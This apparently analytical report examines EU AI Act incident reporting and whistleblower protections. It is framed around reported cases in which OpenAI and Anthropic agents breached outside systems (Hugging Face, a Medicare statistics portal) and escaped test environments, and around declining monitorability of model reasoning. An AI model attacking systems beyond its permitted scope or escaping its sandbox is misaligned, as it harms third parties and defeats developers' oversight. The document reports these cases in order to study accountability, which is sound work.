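OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, together with further cases of misalignment, in which models take actions their developers did not intend. Euractiv describes it as an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The framework starts from how a model behaves, so it can cover an event, like the wiki, that falls outside the AI Act's list of harms. But OpenAI can change the framework because it is the company's own.

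In its August account, the company had already promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe automated alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules would settle who can stop a dangerous test, which Measure 8.1 of the Code leaves open. They do not address whether stopping an expensive test by mistake would count against an engineer in a performance review.

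The clearest admission of delay came from OpenAI and concerned an incident in Australia, where one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public email address. In its apology, OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

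The Code's short first report is meant to prevent this kind of delay. Australia had no equivalent arrangement with OpenAI, and the company's use of a public inbox suggests that it did not know whom to tell. A standing contact at a regulator gives companies one less excuse for reporting late.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach but before the wiki and RubyGems incidents became public. In early September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the AI Office had sent its first information requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One of the three topics in the requests was whether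 companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

The panel is a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. Its members raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported and that leading developers are building more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed on 14 October that the Commission was looking into the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, officials judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether OpenAI's incident report was among the documents the AI Office found insufficient.

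The Commission had opened no formal proceedings by early December, although several outlets have described these steps as an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' answers, according to Stanciuc. The Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they affected any organisations based in the EU.

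People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that reading, the Commission would not need to settle the dispute over what counts as a serious incident, because the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks does not depend on that definition. The research exclusion would still be an obstacle.

Timing may also make a fine harder to impose, because the agents attacked Hugging Face in July and the Commission could only impose fines from 2 August. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so a company could argue that it cannot be fined for earlier conduct. The Commission could answer that the duties had already applied for a year, or it could concentrate on failures that continued into August and September. A fine for a report still missing after 2 August would be easier to defend than one for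 a badly sealed test in July.

For legal filtering, which questions the AI Office asks matters more than the size of any fine. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen named security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used as subjects of the requests, but not risk culture, internal escalation or warnings from staff. Yet OpenAI's own account makes it fairly clear that the most useful question is what happened to the observations a team made in late May. The AI Office could ask for the team's original messages, and ask separately who read them before 5 July.

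Both companies now also have to consider US regulators and courts. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Engineers at either company now have more reason than in May to expect that an opposing lawyer will eventually read any alarmed note they write.

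### How much of this was legal filtering?

The silence between late May and 5 July is the closest example of a warning being softened or lost at its source. People at OpenAI had seen agents do things they should not have been able to do, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what this meant. But strange behaviour is common in training, and the team may not have recognised this as important. The researchers and the security staff may also have used different systems. OpenAI blames weak escalation, which is plausible, and there is no public evidence that anyone kept quiet for fear of a regulator.

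There is no public evidence that lawyers moved a discussion into a closed channel in any of these cases. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because such discussions are meant to be confidential.

The RubyGems case best fits the pattern of a company classing an event below the reporting threshold. OpenAI had a legal reason to describe its agents' actions as mildly as possible, since the mildest description would mean that it owed no report. Honest doubt explains the decision equally well. The facts were uncertain, the Act is vague, and a company that could not confirm an attempted attack might reasonably decline to report one. Knowing whether OpenAI raised the case with the AI Office before the researchers published would help to distinguish these explanations, because a company in honest doubt has little reason to avoid asking the Office.

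Late reporting is the best documented of the four. OpenAI admitted that it waited to report in Australia, and its leaders reportedly knew about the wiki for weeks. The reason for the delay is less certain. A company may want to finish an investigation first out of legal caution, or because its engineers are reluctant to announce something they only half understand. The AI Office was dissatisfied with the voluntary documents, which suggests that they contained too little for a regulator's purposes, though companies rarely volunteer as much as regulators would like.

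The delay over Hugging Face occurred because OpenAI had not noticed the attack, not because it was withholding the news. Once it made the connection, it quickly disclosed its involvement, the next day. Whistleblower protections would not have helped much to detect the attack sooner, but running the monitoring system on the tests would have.

OpenAI's August account is also evidence against heavy filtering. In it, OpenAI admitted that a team had seen warning signs weeks earlier, which a claimant could use to argue negligence. OpenAI also allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report. A legal department concerned only with limiting liability would have advised against both.

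However, Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. OpenAI published much less about the wiki and RubyGems incidents until outsiders found those incidents. It may have disclosed events according to how serious they were, or it may have disclosed what it could no longer conceal. Both explanations fit these three cases about equally well, because the most serious event was also the one with a victim who noticed.

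Internal records could show which of these explanations is right. If messages from the spring show engineers calling the wiki alarming and managers or lawyers deciding to say nothing, that would support legal filtering. If they show that nobody thought the wiki was important, the problem was OpenAI's judgement and detection. The AI Office can request those messages. It could also learn a good deal from people who worked at OpenAI at the time, so the treatment of the company's safety staff in the autumn of 2026 is relevant to these incidents too.

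## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the breach. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while they say the company punished them for work that was part of their jobs.

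### OpenAI's account

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct.

OpenAI replied to the researchers' public criticism on 9 October. It said the dismissals followed a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI added that the breach went beyond what the three had described, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026).

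OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or who received it. The company may have good reasons, since a precise description could reveal the secret it wants to protect, and employers often say little about dismissals that could end up in court.

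### The researchers' account

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side on 8 October in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives a separate explanation for each researcher.

Korbak wrote on X that talking to METR was his job. He did so during an unprecedented investigation, while OpenAI was still developing its internal policies "in real time", and he says he tried to follow those policies as they stood. OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

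Balesni was working with other organisations on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can oversee a model by reading the reasoning it writes out. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He says that in his exit call OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any.

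Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages then appeared in her own inbox without a label. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking information for a September article in the technology news site *The Information* about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They had also heard a rumour that a board-level memo had been shared, but say nobody at OpenAI ever put this allegation to them. Their main concern in the letter is that colleagues who do not know what is permitted will become afraid to speak.

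### What supports each account

Some public facts favour OpenAI. By the researchers' own count, 394 of its employees had signed a petition about slowing the development of the most advanced AI, and there is no public sign that the company dismissed anyone for signing. Jakub Pachocki, one of its research leaders, had said publicly that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction", so Balesni's subject was not taboo. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had no reason to single out three people for views that hundreds of their colleagues shared.

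The researchers can answer that they did more than sign the petition. Wang coined the term "pacing", which it used, and Korbak was the main technical link to an outside investigation of the company's worst incident. The lack of written reasons also supports them, because an employer that has finished a thorough investigation should be able to tell an employee what it found.

OpenAI's position on METR is unclear. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. But OpenAI told NPR that the misconduct went "beyond" work with an evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint.

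Contact with METR was already politically sensitive. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI citing reports and research that the company may have limited the independent audit by METR and Redwood Research. A company under that suspicion might want tighter control over what its staff tell auditors, but it would also know that dismissing the auditors' main contact would look bad. This makes it less likely that OpenAI acted without some evidence it considered serious.

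Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can share more than the rules allow out of concern for safety, and the reasons may differ among the three.

### Does the Code's no-retaliation item apply?

The Code's item on retaliation concerns people who give competent authorities information about systemic risk. The table applies the item's main conditions to the researchers' own account, which is the version of events most favourable to them.

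| Condition | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from work for the company | Yes | Yes | Yes, though she says she saw it by accident |
| About systemic risk | Yes: the breach involved cyber offence and loss of control | Probably: monitorability helps a company keep control of its models | Unknown: the subject of the email is not public |
| Given to a competent authority | No: METR is a private non-profit | No: he dealt with outside safety organisations | No: she describes no disclosure to anyone outside |
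| Detriment | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

The third condition excludes all three cases from the item. Even if everything in the researchers' letter is true, OpenAI did not dismiss them for informing an authority. If OpenAI's account is true, the item does not apply for a second reason, because the company dismissed them for breaching its information rules, not for giving a warning.

The broad reading of the item, under which it also protects people who publish information, barely helps Korbak's case. A detailed report on the breach came out in late August, and he could argue that he had helped to bring that information to the public. But METR published the report, and OpenAI had invited METR in.

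The broad reading would be more useful to the three researchers from now on. Their letter contains information about systemic risk, including that monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models. If OpenAI sued them for publishing it, they could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation. Their argument would be stronger if they sent the same information to the AI Office, because the item also covers former staff.

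Under the Code, a METR employee who reported a danger at OpenAI to the AI Office would probably be protected, but the OpenAI employee who had told METR about it would not, unless the AI Office accepted that passing information through an intermediary counts as "providing" it. Yet the Code generally has signatories bring in independent evaluators, whose work depends on what employees tell them.

### Other signs of a healthy risk culture

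Several of the Code's other indicators fit the case better, including that staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk. If OpenAI dismissed Balesni because his work on monitorability got in the way of its commercial plans, as he believes, that would be strong evidence against a healthy culture. If he disclosed secrets after managers had told him not to, the dismissal would be weak evidence about whether staff can challenge decisions.

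Another indicator is that staff who assess risk have enough independence. Korbak was helping outsiders investigate his own employer, and someone in that role needs some protection from executives who may dislike the findings. Independent staff must still respect confidentiality, as auditors routinely do. But if a company can remove the contact person over how he communicated without saying what he did wrong, his successor will probably clear every message with a lawyer first, which would be legal filtering even if nobody intended it.

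The indicator on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns matters under both accounts. Colleagues respond to what they believe happened, so a justified dismissal can silence them as effectively as an unjust one if they do not know the reason. Wang described the message to those who remain as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". OpenAI gave staff the opposite message in its memo, but employees cannot easily rely on it without knowing what the three did wrong.

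OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty without publishing anyone's personnel file. It could tell staff, for example, that the violations included sending a board document to an outsider without approval, if that is what happened. An anonymous survey of the safety teams, compared with one from before October, would give some idea of how much damage the dismissals had done. The AI Office would not need to decide who is right before asking whether OpenAI has conducted such a survey.

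### Which whistleblower law could apply

Neither the press reports nor the researchers' letter gives the office where each of the three worked. San Francisco is the most likely, because OpenAI has its headquarters there. But the company also has staff in London, and Wang and Balesni had both worked for organisations based in Britain before joining it. The location matters because the law on talking to an evaluator differs from place to place.

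In California, the three could well be "covered employees" under SB 53, since their work concerned the risks of advanced models, but METR is not among the recipients that the statute lists. California's general whistleblower law has a similar list of recipients. It protects a disclosure even if making it is part of the employee's job, so Korbak's point that he was paid to talk to METR would not count against him. However, METR would still be the wrong recipient.

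Balesni's internal conversations might give him a better claim, since both Californian laws can protect reports to managers and executives. He would have to show that he told them about a violation of the law, or about a danger serious enough to fall under SB 53, and that this contributed to his dismissal. So far he has described these conversations as coordination with people who supported his work, which does not sound like a complaint. All three could also bring a separate claim under Californian case law that their dismissals violated public policy, but they would have to tie that policy to a specific law.

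British law could help Korbak more. The Public Interest Disclosure Act treats a worker who tells an outsider about a danger, using a procedure the employer has authorised, as having told the employer. If OpenAI had authorised Korbak to take concerns to METR, a disclosure within that procedure might be protected. OpenAI would reply that he went outside the procedure, so a tribunal would have to examine what he was allowed to share.

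The EU's Whistleblower Directive would apply only if one of the researchers worked in a member state. Even then, METR was investigating an incident for OpenAI, not running the company's internal reporting channel, so an employee who told METR about a breach of the AI Act would have trouble claiming that the report was protected.

Wang would have the most difficulty under any of these laws because, by her own account, she was not dismissed for giving a warning. She mainly complains that the punishment was unfair. In Britain, an employee with enough service could bring that claim without being a whistleblower, but at-will staff in the United States normally cannot.

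None of the three is known to have sued OpenAI by early December, and the AI Office is not known to have commented on the case. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on its model until independent oversight exists. The request puts political pressure on the company but gives the three no legal rights.

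### When a disclosure is both a leak and a warning

Suppose the researcher in the running example emails METR the log of the agent's intrusion. The email would be both a useful warning and a security breach, because the log exposes a dangerous hole in the company's simulation, along with passwords and a method that criminals could copy.

AI developers have good reasons to restrict such emails. Under the Code, signatories consider threats from insiders as well as from outside hackers. Each additional copy of a sensitive file is another that could be stolen. A developer could hardly claim to have good security if it let any employee decide what to send outside the company and to whom.

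A rule broad enough to stop leaks also covers most useful warnings, because an evaluator can do much more with a test's log than with a statement that someone is worried about the test. Under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, the outcome depends on what the company has authorised. OpenAI says its rules were clear, while the researchers say the rules were still developing. A general ban on sharing secrets could have been clear even if its application to an unprecedented audit was not.

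Outsiders could learn more from the way OpenAI applied its rules than from their wording:

- If OpenAI wrote the relevant rule before the researchers shared the information, and they had seen it, its case is much stronger.
- If other employees shared equally sensitive material with customers or investors and kept their jobs, the researchers' case is stronger.
- If the people who decided on the dismissals did not know about the three's disagreements with the company, retaliation is less likely.

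The AI Office could ask for documents on each of these points. It has an interest in whether a signatory enforces confidentiality more strictly against people who report problems than against others, although it cannot reinstate anyone.

Companies could also prevent many of these disputes. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations in a memo, NPR reports. A workable rule might let staff share any incident log with approved evaluators once someone has removed passwords and personal data, but forbid them to share model weights or unreleased designs. For anything in between, a named person outside the team responsible for the incident could decide within a day or two. Staff would then have a written answer to rely on if a manager later objected.

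### What embedded assessors change for staff

Since the dismissals, OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outside evaluators a more permanent place inside the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

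OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but that did not happen. They had also feared that evaluators would get narrower access. In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators what the researchers described as "ongoing, employee-like access". The second fear is harder to judge because an agreed scope could be almost that broad or much narrower.

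The most useful change for employees is that they may no longer need to send anything outside the company. If an assessor can already open the test logs, a researcher can suggest looking at a particular run. The assessor then reads the file using their own access rights, and nobody has to decide whether an attachment disclosed too much. Assessors can also find problems that staff were afraid to mention, if the records contain evidence of them.

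This works only for records within the assessor's scope. With four assessors at OpenAI, an employee might be allowed to discuss a failed test with one but break a rule by discussing it with another. The company could avoid this by telling all staff what each assessor may see, and by promising not to punish honest mistakes about those limits.

The comparison with bank examiners has a legal weakness. A bank employee who speaks to an examiner has told the authorities, because examiners work for a public regulator, whereas a METR assessor with a desk inside Anthropic still works for a private non-profit. The new agreements therefore do not extend the protections of the Code's no-retaliation item or SB 53 to conversations with assessors. A company that promises in its employment contracts not to retaliate against staff who report to the AI Office could extend that promise to staff who tell an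 assessor about a safety problem.

Assessors also depend on the company for access, which limits what they can do for an employee in trouble. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. It may have had a duty of confidentiality or not known the facts. But OpenAI was also finalising its contracts with outside assessors at the time, and METR, which became one of them, had reason to be careful about criticising the company.

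OpenAI's right to request delays could also slow a public warning. If the danger is urgent, an employee at either company would do better to both show the assessor where to look and report it to the AI Office, because the Code's promise applies only if they report to the AI Office.

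## How aviation and banking protect candid reporting

Regulators in aviation and banking dealt with staff who were afraid to speak up long before AI agents existed. European law protects pilots and air traffic controllers who report their own mistakes. After the financial crisis, bank supervisors began to examine whether employees felt safe disagreeing with their bosses.

### Danish air traffic control before and after 2001

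Before 2001, a Danish controller who admitted letting two aircraft get too close risked prosecution, and many said nothing. GAIN Working Group E, an international group on aviation safety, describes how the chairman of the controllers' association explained the problem on national television in 2000. Parliament took it up and passed a law that came into force in August 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation encyclopedia, sets out the main rules:

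- Controllers, pilots, certified mechanics and certified airports must report safety events, and may have to pay a fine if they do not.
- Reporters are immune from prosecution and discipline if they report within 72 hours. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.
- Anyone who breaches the reporter's confidentiality commits an offence.

Staying silent is riskier than reporting, because only people who report get the immunity. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too. An engineer at an AI developer has no comparable reason to be the first to admit a mistake.

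Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, keeps the reports in a locked compartment that only its safety investigators can open. Managers learn a reporter's name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about competence. Naviair may still send a controller for retraining, but not as a punishment. Most investigators also still work as controllers, which makes colleagues more willing to trust them.

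The reform's best-known result, a rise in reports to Naviair from 15 the year before to 980 in the first year, is misleading because the new rules covered many more kinds of event. The 15 earlier reports were apparently all losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the permitted minimum. GAIN puts the number of losses of separation reported after the reform at 40 to 50, roughly three times as many.

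Denmark's own figures support a large but less dramatic rise. The aviation authority counted 3,617 reports in 2002, according to Denmark's paper for an international conference, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). About 24% of them, or some 870, came from air traffic control, close to Naviair's figure. Reports of operational events in flight, which pilots had also filed under the old system, rose by more than 75%.

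Air traffic generally fell after the attacks of September 2001, so the extra reports probably reflect greater candour rather than more near collisions. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the immunity, because Denmark made reporting compulsory at the same time. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, a study of learning from incidents, notes that every system that switched to confidential reporting saw a huge increase in reports, but Denmark is one of its examples.

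More reports also don't automatically mean fewer accidents. The clearest safety benefit in the Danish paper is that the reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have entered a runway by mistake. The authority and the companies concerned then acted to prevent this.

### The EU's rules for the whole industry

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) has applied similar ideas to civil aviation across the EU since November 2015. It requires individuals as well as companies to report. Pilots, engineers, controllers and ground staff must report significant risks within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, and their employer then has 72 hours to inform the authorities. Other staff can report through a separate voluntary channel, which also accepts reports of anything else the reporter considers a hazard.

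Near misses count, because the Regulation covers any event that could endanger an aircraft or a person if nobody corrects it. Under the same rules, the researcher in the running example, who read the log of the agent's intrusion on Wednesday 3 June, would have to file a report by Saturday 6 June. The company would then have to pass it on by Tuesday 9 June at the latest. Both would have to report even if nobody yet knew whether the agent had copied anything.

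Several provisions make it harder to soften a report on its way to the authorities. Each aviation company must appoint people to handle reports independently, and may reveal names to other staff only when an investigation absolutely requires it. It must also check that the report in its database is consistent with the information it first collected. The Code has no such check, although it would be one of the simplest ways to detect legal filtering. The aviation company must send the authorities a preliminary analysis within 30 days if it identifies a risk, and normally a final one within three months. The Code sets no fixed deadline for a developer's root cause analysis.

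The Regulation protects both the people who report and the people whom a report mentions:

- Authorities and companies may not use reports to attribute blame or liability.
- Employers may not penalise staff because of what a report contains.
- In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use the report against them.
- Member states must not start proceedings over unintentional breaches of the law that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law takes precedence.

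Companies must write internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives, and employees can complain to a national body if their employer breaks the principles.

The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. The bar for losing protection is high. An engineer who misconfigured the network in a simulation would keep the protection, but one who switched off monitoring to get results faster, knowing that agents had already escaped, probably would not.

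The Regulation does not stop injured people from suing under national law, so aviation has not solved the civil liability problem that also worries AI developers' lawyers.

### Whether just culture holds in practice

Reporting has increased under the Regulation. In its evaluation, the European Commission (2021) found that the central EU database received 291,458 reports in 2019, compared with just over 200,000 in 2015. The increase was larger than expected from the growth in air traffic, and the reports were also about 10% more complete. In *Aviation safety* (2021), its news article on the evaluation, the Commission credits the Regulation with helping to improve safety, but in the evaluation itself it considers it impossible to conclude this with certainty.

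The evidence on protection is weaker. Eleven member states had failed to appoint a proper body to oversee just culture, and the Commission opened proceedings against them. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew whether their country had such a body, and 23 of 25 representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after the authorities received them. Companies were adopting internal rules, but the Commission could not tell whether they followed them, and it heard of a few cases that seemed to directly contradict just culture principles.

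Prosecutors are a particular difficulty because the Regulation leaves national criminal law intact. Member states are supposed to arrange in advance how aviation and judicial authorities will handle safety reports, but only seven had done so. Dutch prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998, and incident reporting reportedly fell by about half the following year. Hudson's paper *Drawing the Line*, in the Dutch parliamentary record, lists fear of prosecution for volunteered mistakes among the reasons people don't report. It also lists fear of looking unprofessional and fear of bringing bad news to people in authority, and no immunity can remove those two.

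In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, 84% trusted their airline's just culture, but 33% said they had not reported or had under-reported safety information. In an earlier Australian survey, the figures were 57% and 53%. Europe's binding protection may explain part of the difference, though the surveys can't establish this. According to *How safe is Europe's ultra-safe aviation industry?*, a statement by the European pilots' association ECA, only 23% of pilots thought that national authorities managed safety reports well.

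Insecure jobs also weaken the protection for candid reporting. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *New EU study warns* (2025) describes a Ghent University survey of thousands of pilots and cabin crew at more than 100 airlines. Travel Tomorrow reports that the share of pilots who felt able to adapt instructions for safety reasons had fallen from 82% in 2014 to 50%, and that as many as 30% hesitated because of possible damage to their careers. These figures concern decisions in the cockpit rather than reporting, but the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has also warned that contract insecurity may deter crew from reporting fatigue, according to Aviation Today's *EASA Report Exposes Safety Reporting Divide And Rising Aircrew Fatigue Concerns*. An employer can decline to renew a contract without mentioning a report. Contractors who test models for AI developers may also fear losing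 work if they report concerns.

The evidence suggests that legal protection makes people report much more, but that most still have some fear of doing so. The Danish system probably worked better than the EU average because controllers knew the investigators, saw what happened to their reports and were protected by a clear criminal penalty for leaks.

### What bank supervisors look for

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014) called weak risk culture a root cause of the global financial crisis. Its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014) groups the signs of a sound culture under four headings, all of which have some equivalent in Commitment 8 of the Code.

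| FSB indicator | What supervisors look for | Closest match in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Leaders follow the values they announce, check that staff share them and learn from past failures | Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the Framework |
| Accountability | Staff know who owns each risk, can escalate concerns without reprisal, and face consequences for excessive risk-taking | Measure 8.1 on responsibilities; use of reporting channels; no retaliation for informing the authorities |
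| Effective communication and challenge | Managers welcome dissent, and risk and audit staff have real standing | Staff can challenge decisions; risk staff are independent |
| Incentives | Pay, promotion and succession reward sound risk-taking | Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking; nothing on promotion |

The FSB's list is better for candour in one respect. The FSB looks for ways for employees to raise concerns about a product or practice that makes them uncomfortable, even if they do not allege wrongdoing. This fits an engineer with a vague worry about a model much better than the Code does. The FSB also expects staff to be able to use whistleblowing procedures without reprisal, whereas the Code's indicator on retaliation covers only reports to the authorities. The Code adds anonymous staff surveys and yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy.

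Neither list is binding. The FSB's guidance matters in practice because national supervisors already have staff who visit banks, talk to directors and can order changes. The FSB also warns supervisors not to treat the indicators as a checklist. The Code makes that mistake easy, because a signatory can collect evidence for the easiest items and nobody visits regularly who might ask about the others.

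### How supervisors examine a bank's culture

The Dutch central bank was an early leader in this work and hired organisational psychologists to do it. Its examiners read minutes, survey staff and interview managers, then compare the answers. They also sit in on board meetings and watch who speaks first, who interrupts and whether anybody changes the chief executive's mind. One problem they have found is a dominant chief executive whose colleagues rarely object. Minutes alone would seldom reveal this, because they look much the same whether everyone agreed or nobody dared to disagree. Directors behave better when an examiner is in the room, but interviews and surveys can help correct for this.

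Australia's bank supervisor, APRA, appointed a panel to examine Commonwealth Bank after a series of scandals. In 2018 the panel reported widespread complacency and an overly collegial style that left too little room for constructive criticism. APRA required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion in capital and removed the last of this requirement in 2022, after the bank carried out a long programme of changes. APRA has also given staff at many financial firms the same survey on risk culture so that it can compare their answers.

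Supervisors have had less success when they identified problems but did not insist on changes. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory issues when it failed in 2023, most of them about governance and controls, according to Starling Insights, whose parent company sells tools for managing culture. Bank staff had treated the findings as a formality, and supervisors had delayed downgrading the bank's ratings. Another Starling Insights report found that many participants in its discussions thought the focus on tone from the top had achieved only limited success.

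Critics also doubt that officials can judge culture fairly. Ashby, Power and Palermo, in *Feedback on the FSB’s Consultative Document*, warned that supervisors might push firms towards cultural stereotypes. A report by Starling Insights describes a prevailing view that risk culture cannot be measured, and pressure in the United States to focus on financial risk instead. These criticisms are stronger against an overall score for a company's culture than against specific checks, such as whether the board ever saw the testing team's objections.

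Bank supervision has produced useful diagnoses, but it has no figure comparable to the Danish rise in reports. It helps candour mainly by letting staff tell an examiner what they would not put in writing. A supervisor who only requests documents would miss what staff say in person.

### The fine on Barclays' chief executive

In June 2016 Barclays, a British bank, received anonymous letters criticising the recruitment of a senior employee and the role of the chief executive, Jes Staley, in it. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written one of the letters. The team got help from an American law enforcement agency but never identified the author. The board learned of the search in early 2017, after an employee raised a concern about it.

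In May 2018 Britain's two main financial regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. The letter concerned him personally, so he had a conflict of interest and should have left the matter to others. The regulators did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job. They also required Barclays to report to them every year on how it handled whistleblowing. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, and in December 2018 New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million over the same episode.

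The fine established that a chief executive can be personally penalised for trying to identify a whistleblower, even if the attempt fails, though critics could fairly call the amount small for someone earning several million pounds a year. Fines under Article 101 of the AI Act fall on the provider, so an executive who tried to unmask an anonymous researcher would face no penalty from the Commission. Neither the Code nor California's SB 53 expressly forbids such an attempt.

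British banks must also make a non-executive director, known as the whistleblowers' champion, responsible for overseeing the independence of their whistleblowing arrangements. The champion does not handle individual cases. The post gives staff some assurance that someone outside management will ask questions if the chief executive interferes. A director on the board's safety committee might give staff at an AI developer similar assurance.

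### Which of these protections the Code has

| Protection | Where it exists | In the Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding protection for staff who report their own mistakes | EU aviation | No |
| A ban on using reports to attribute blame | EU aviation | No; a recital only states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
| Someone independent who receives or oversees reports | EU aviation; British banks | Not required |
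| A supervisor who visits and interviews staff | Banking | No; the AI Office relies mainly on documents |
| Personal fines for executives | British banking | No |

A signatory could provide some of this voluntarily by appointing an independent person to receive near-miss reports, comparing each outgoing report with the researcher's first note, and promising not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they disclose. Aviation companies made a similar voluntary promise in the European Corporate Just Culture Declaration, which ETF helped negotiate. But aviation also has a binding Regulation, so employees can rely on more than the declaration if their employer breaks its promise.

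A code of practice cannot bind courts or prosecutors, so a ban on using reports to assign blame would require legislation. The Code could provide for visits if signatories agreed to them. The private assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can already talk to staff, but they cannot fine a company or order it to change anything.

### Why AI developers are a harder case

Danish controllers mainly feared that the state would prosecute them for a mistake. A researcher at an AI developer is less likely to face prosecution and more likely to fear their employer, which in turn fears fines and lawsuits. Copying the Danish immunity would therefore remove only part of the pressure to stay silent. Extending it to companies would be much harder to justify, because it would protect negligence that the AI Act is meant to punish. A controller's lapse lasts a few seconds, whereas a decision to run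 dangerous tests without monitoring may take weeks and involve several executives.

Denmark's exclusion of accidents suggests a compromise. Legislators could prevent the Commission from using a prompt report of a near miss to fine the developer, but leave it free to act once someone has been harmed. Companies would then have a reason to report escapes early, but also to describe harmful events as near misses, so the AI Office would have to check these reports with the owner of the affected server.

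Anonymity is difficult in AI because only a handful of companies build models covered by the Code's safety chapter. An airline pilot's report is hard to pick out among nearly 300,000 others, but even in aviation, the Commission found that readers could sometimes identify who had filed a report at a small company. If the AI Office published a summary of an agent's attack on a large model-hosting platform, removing OpenAI's name would do little to hide which company was involved. Inside a company, colleagues might easily guess which member of a five-person testing team had reported a problem.

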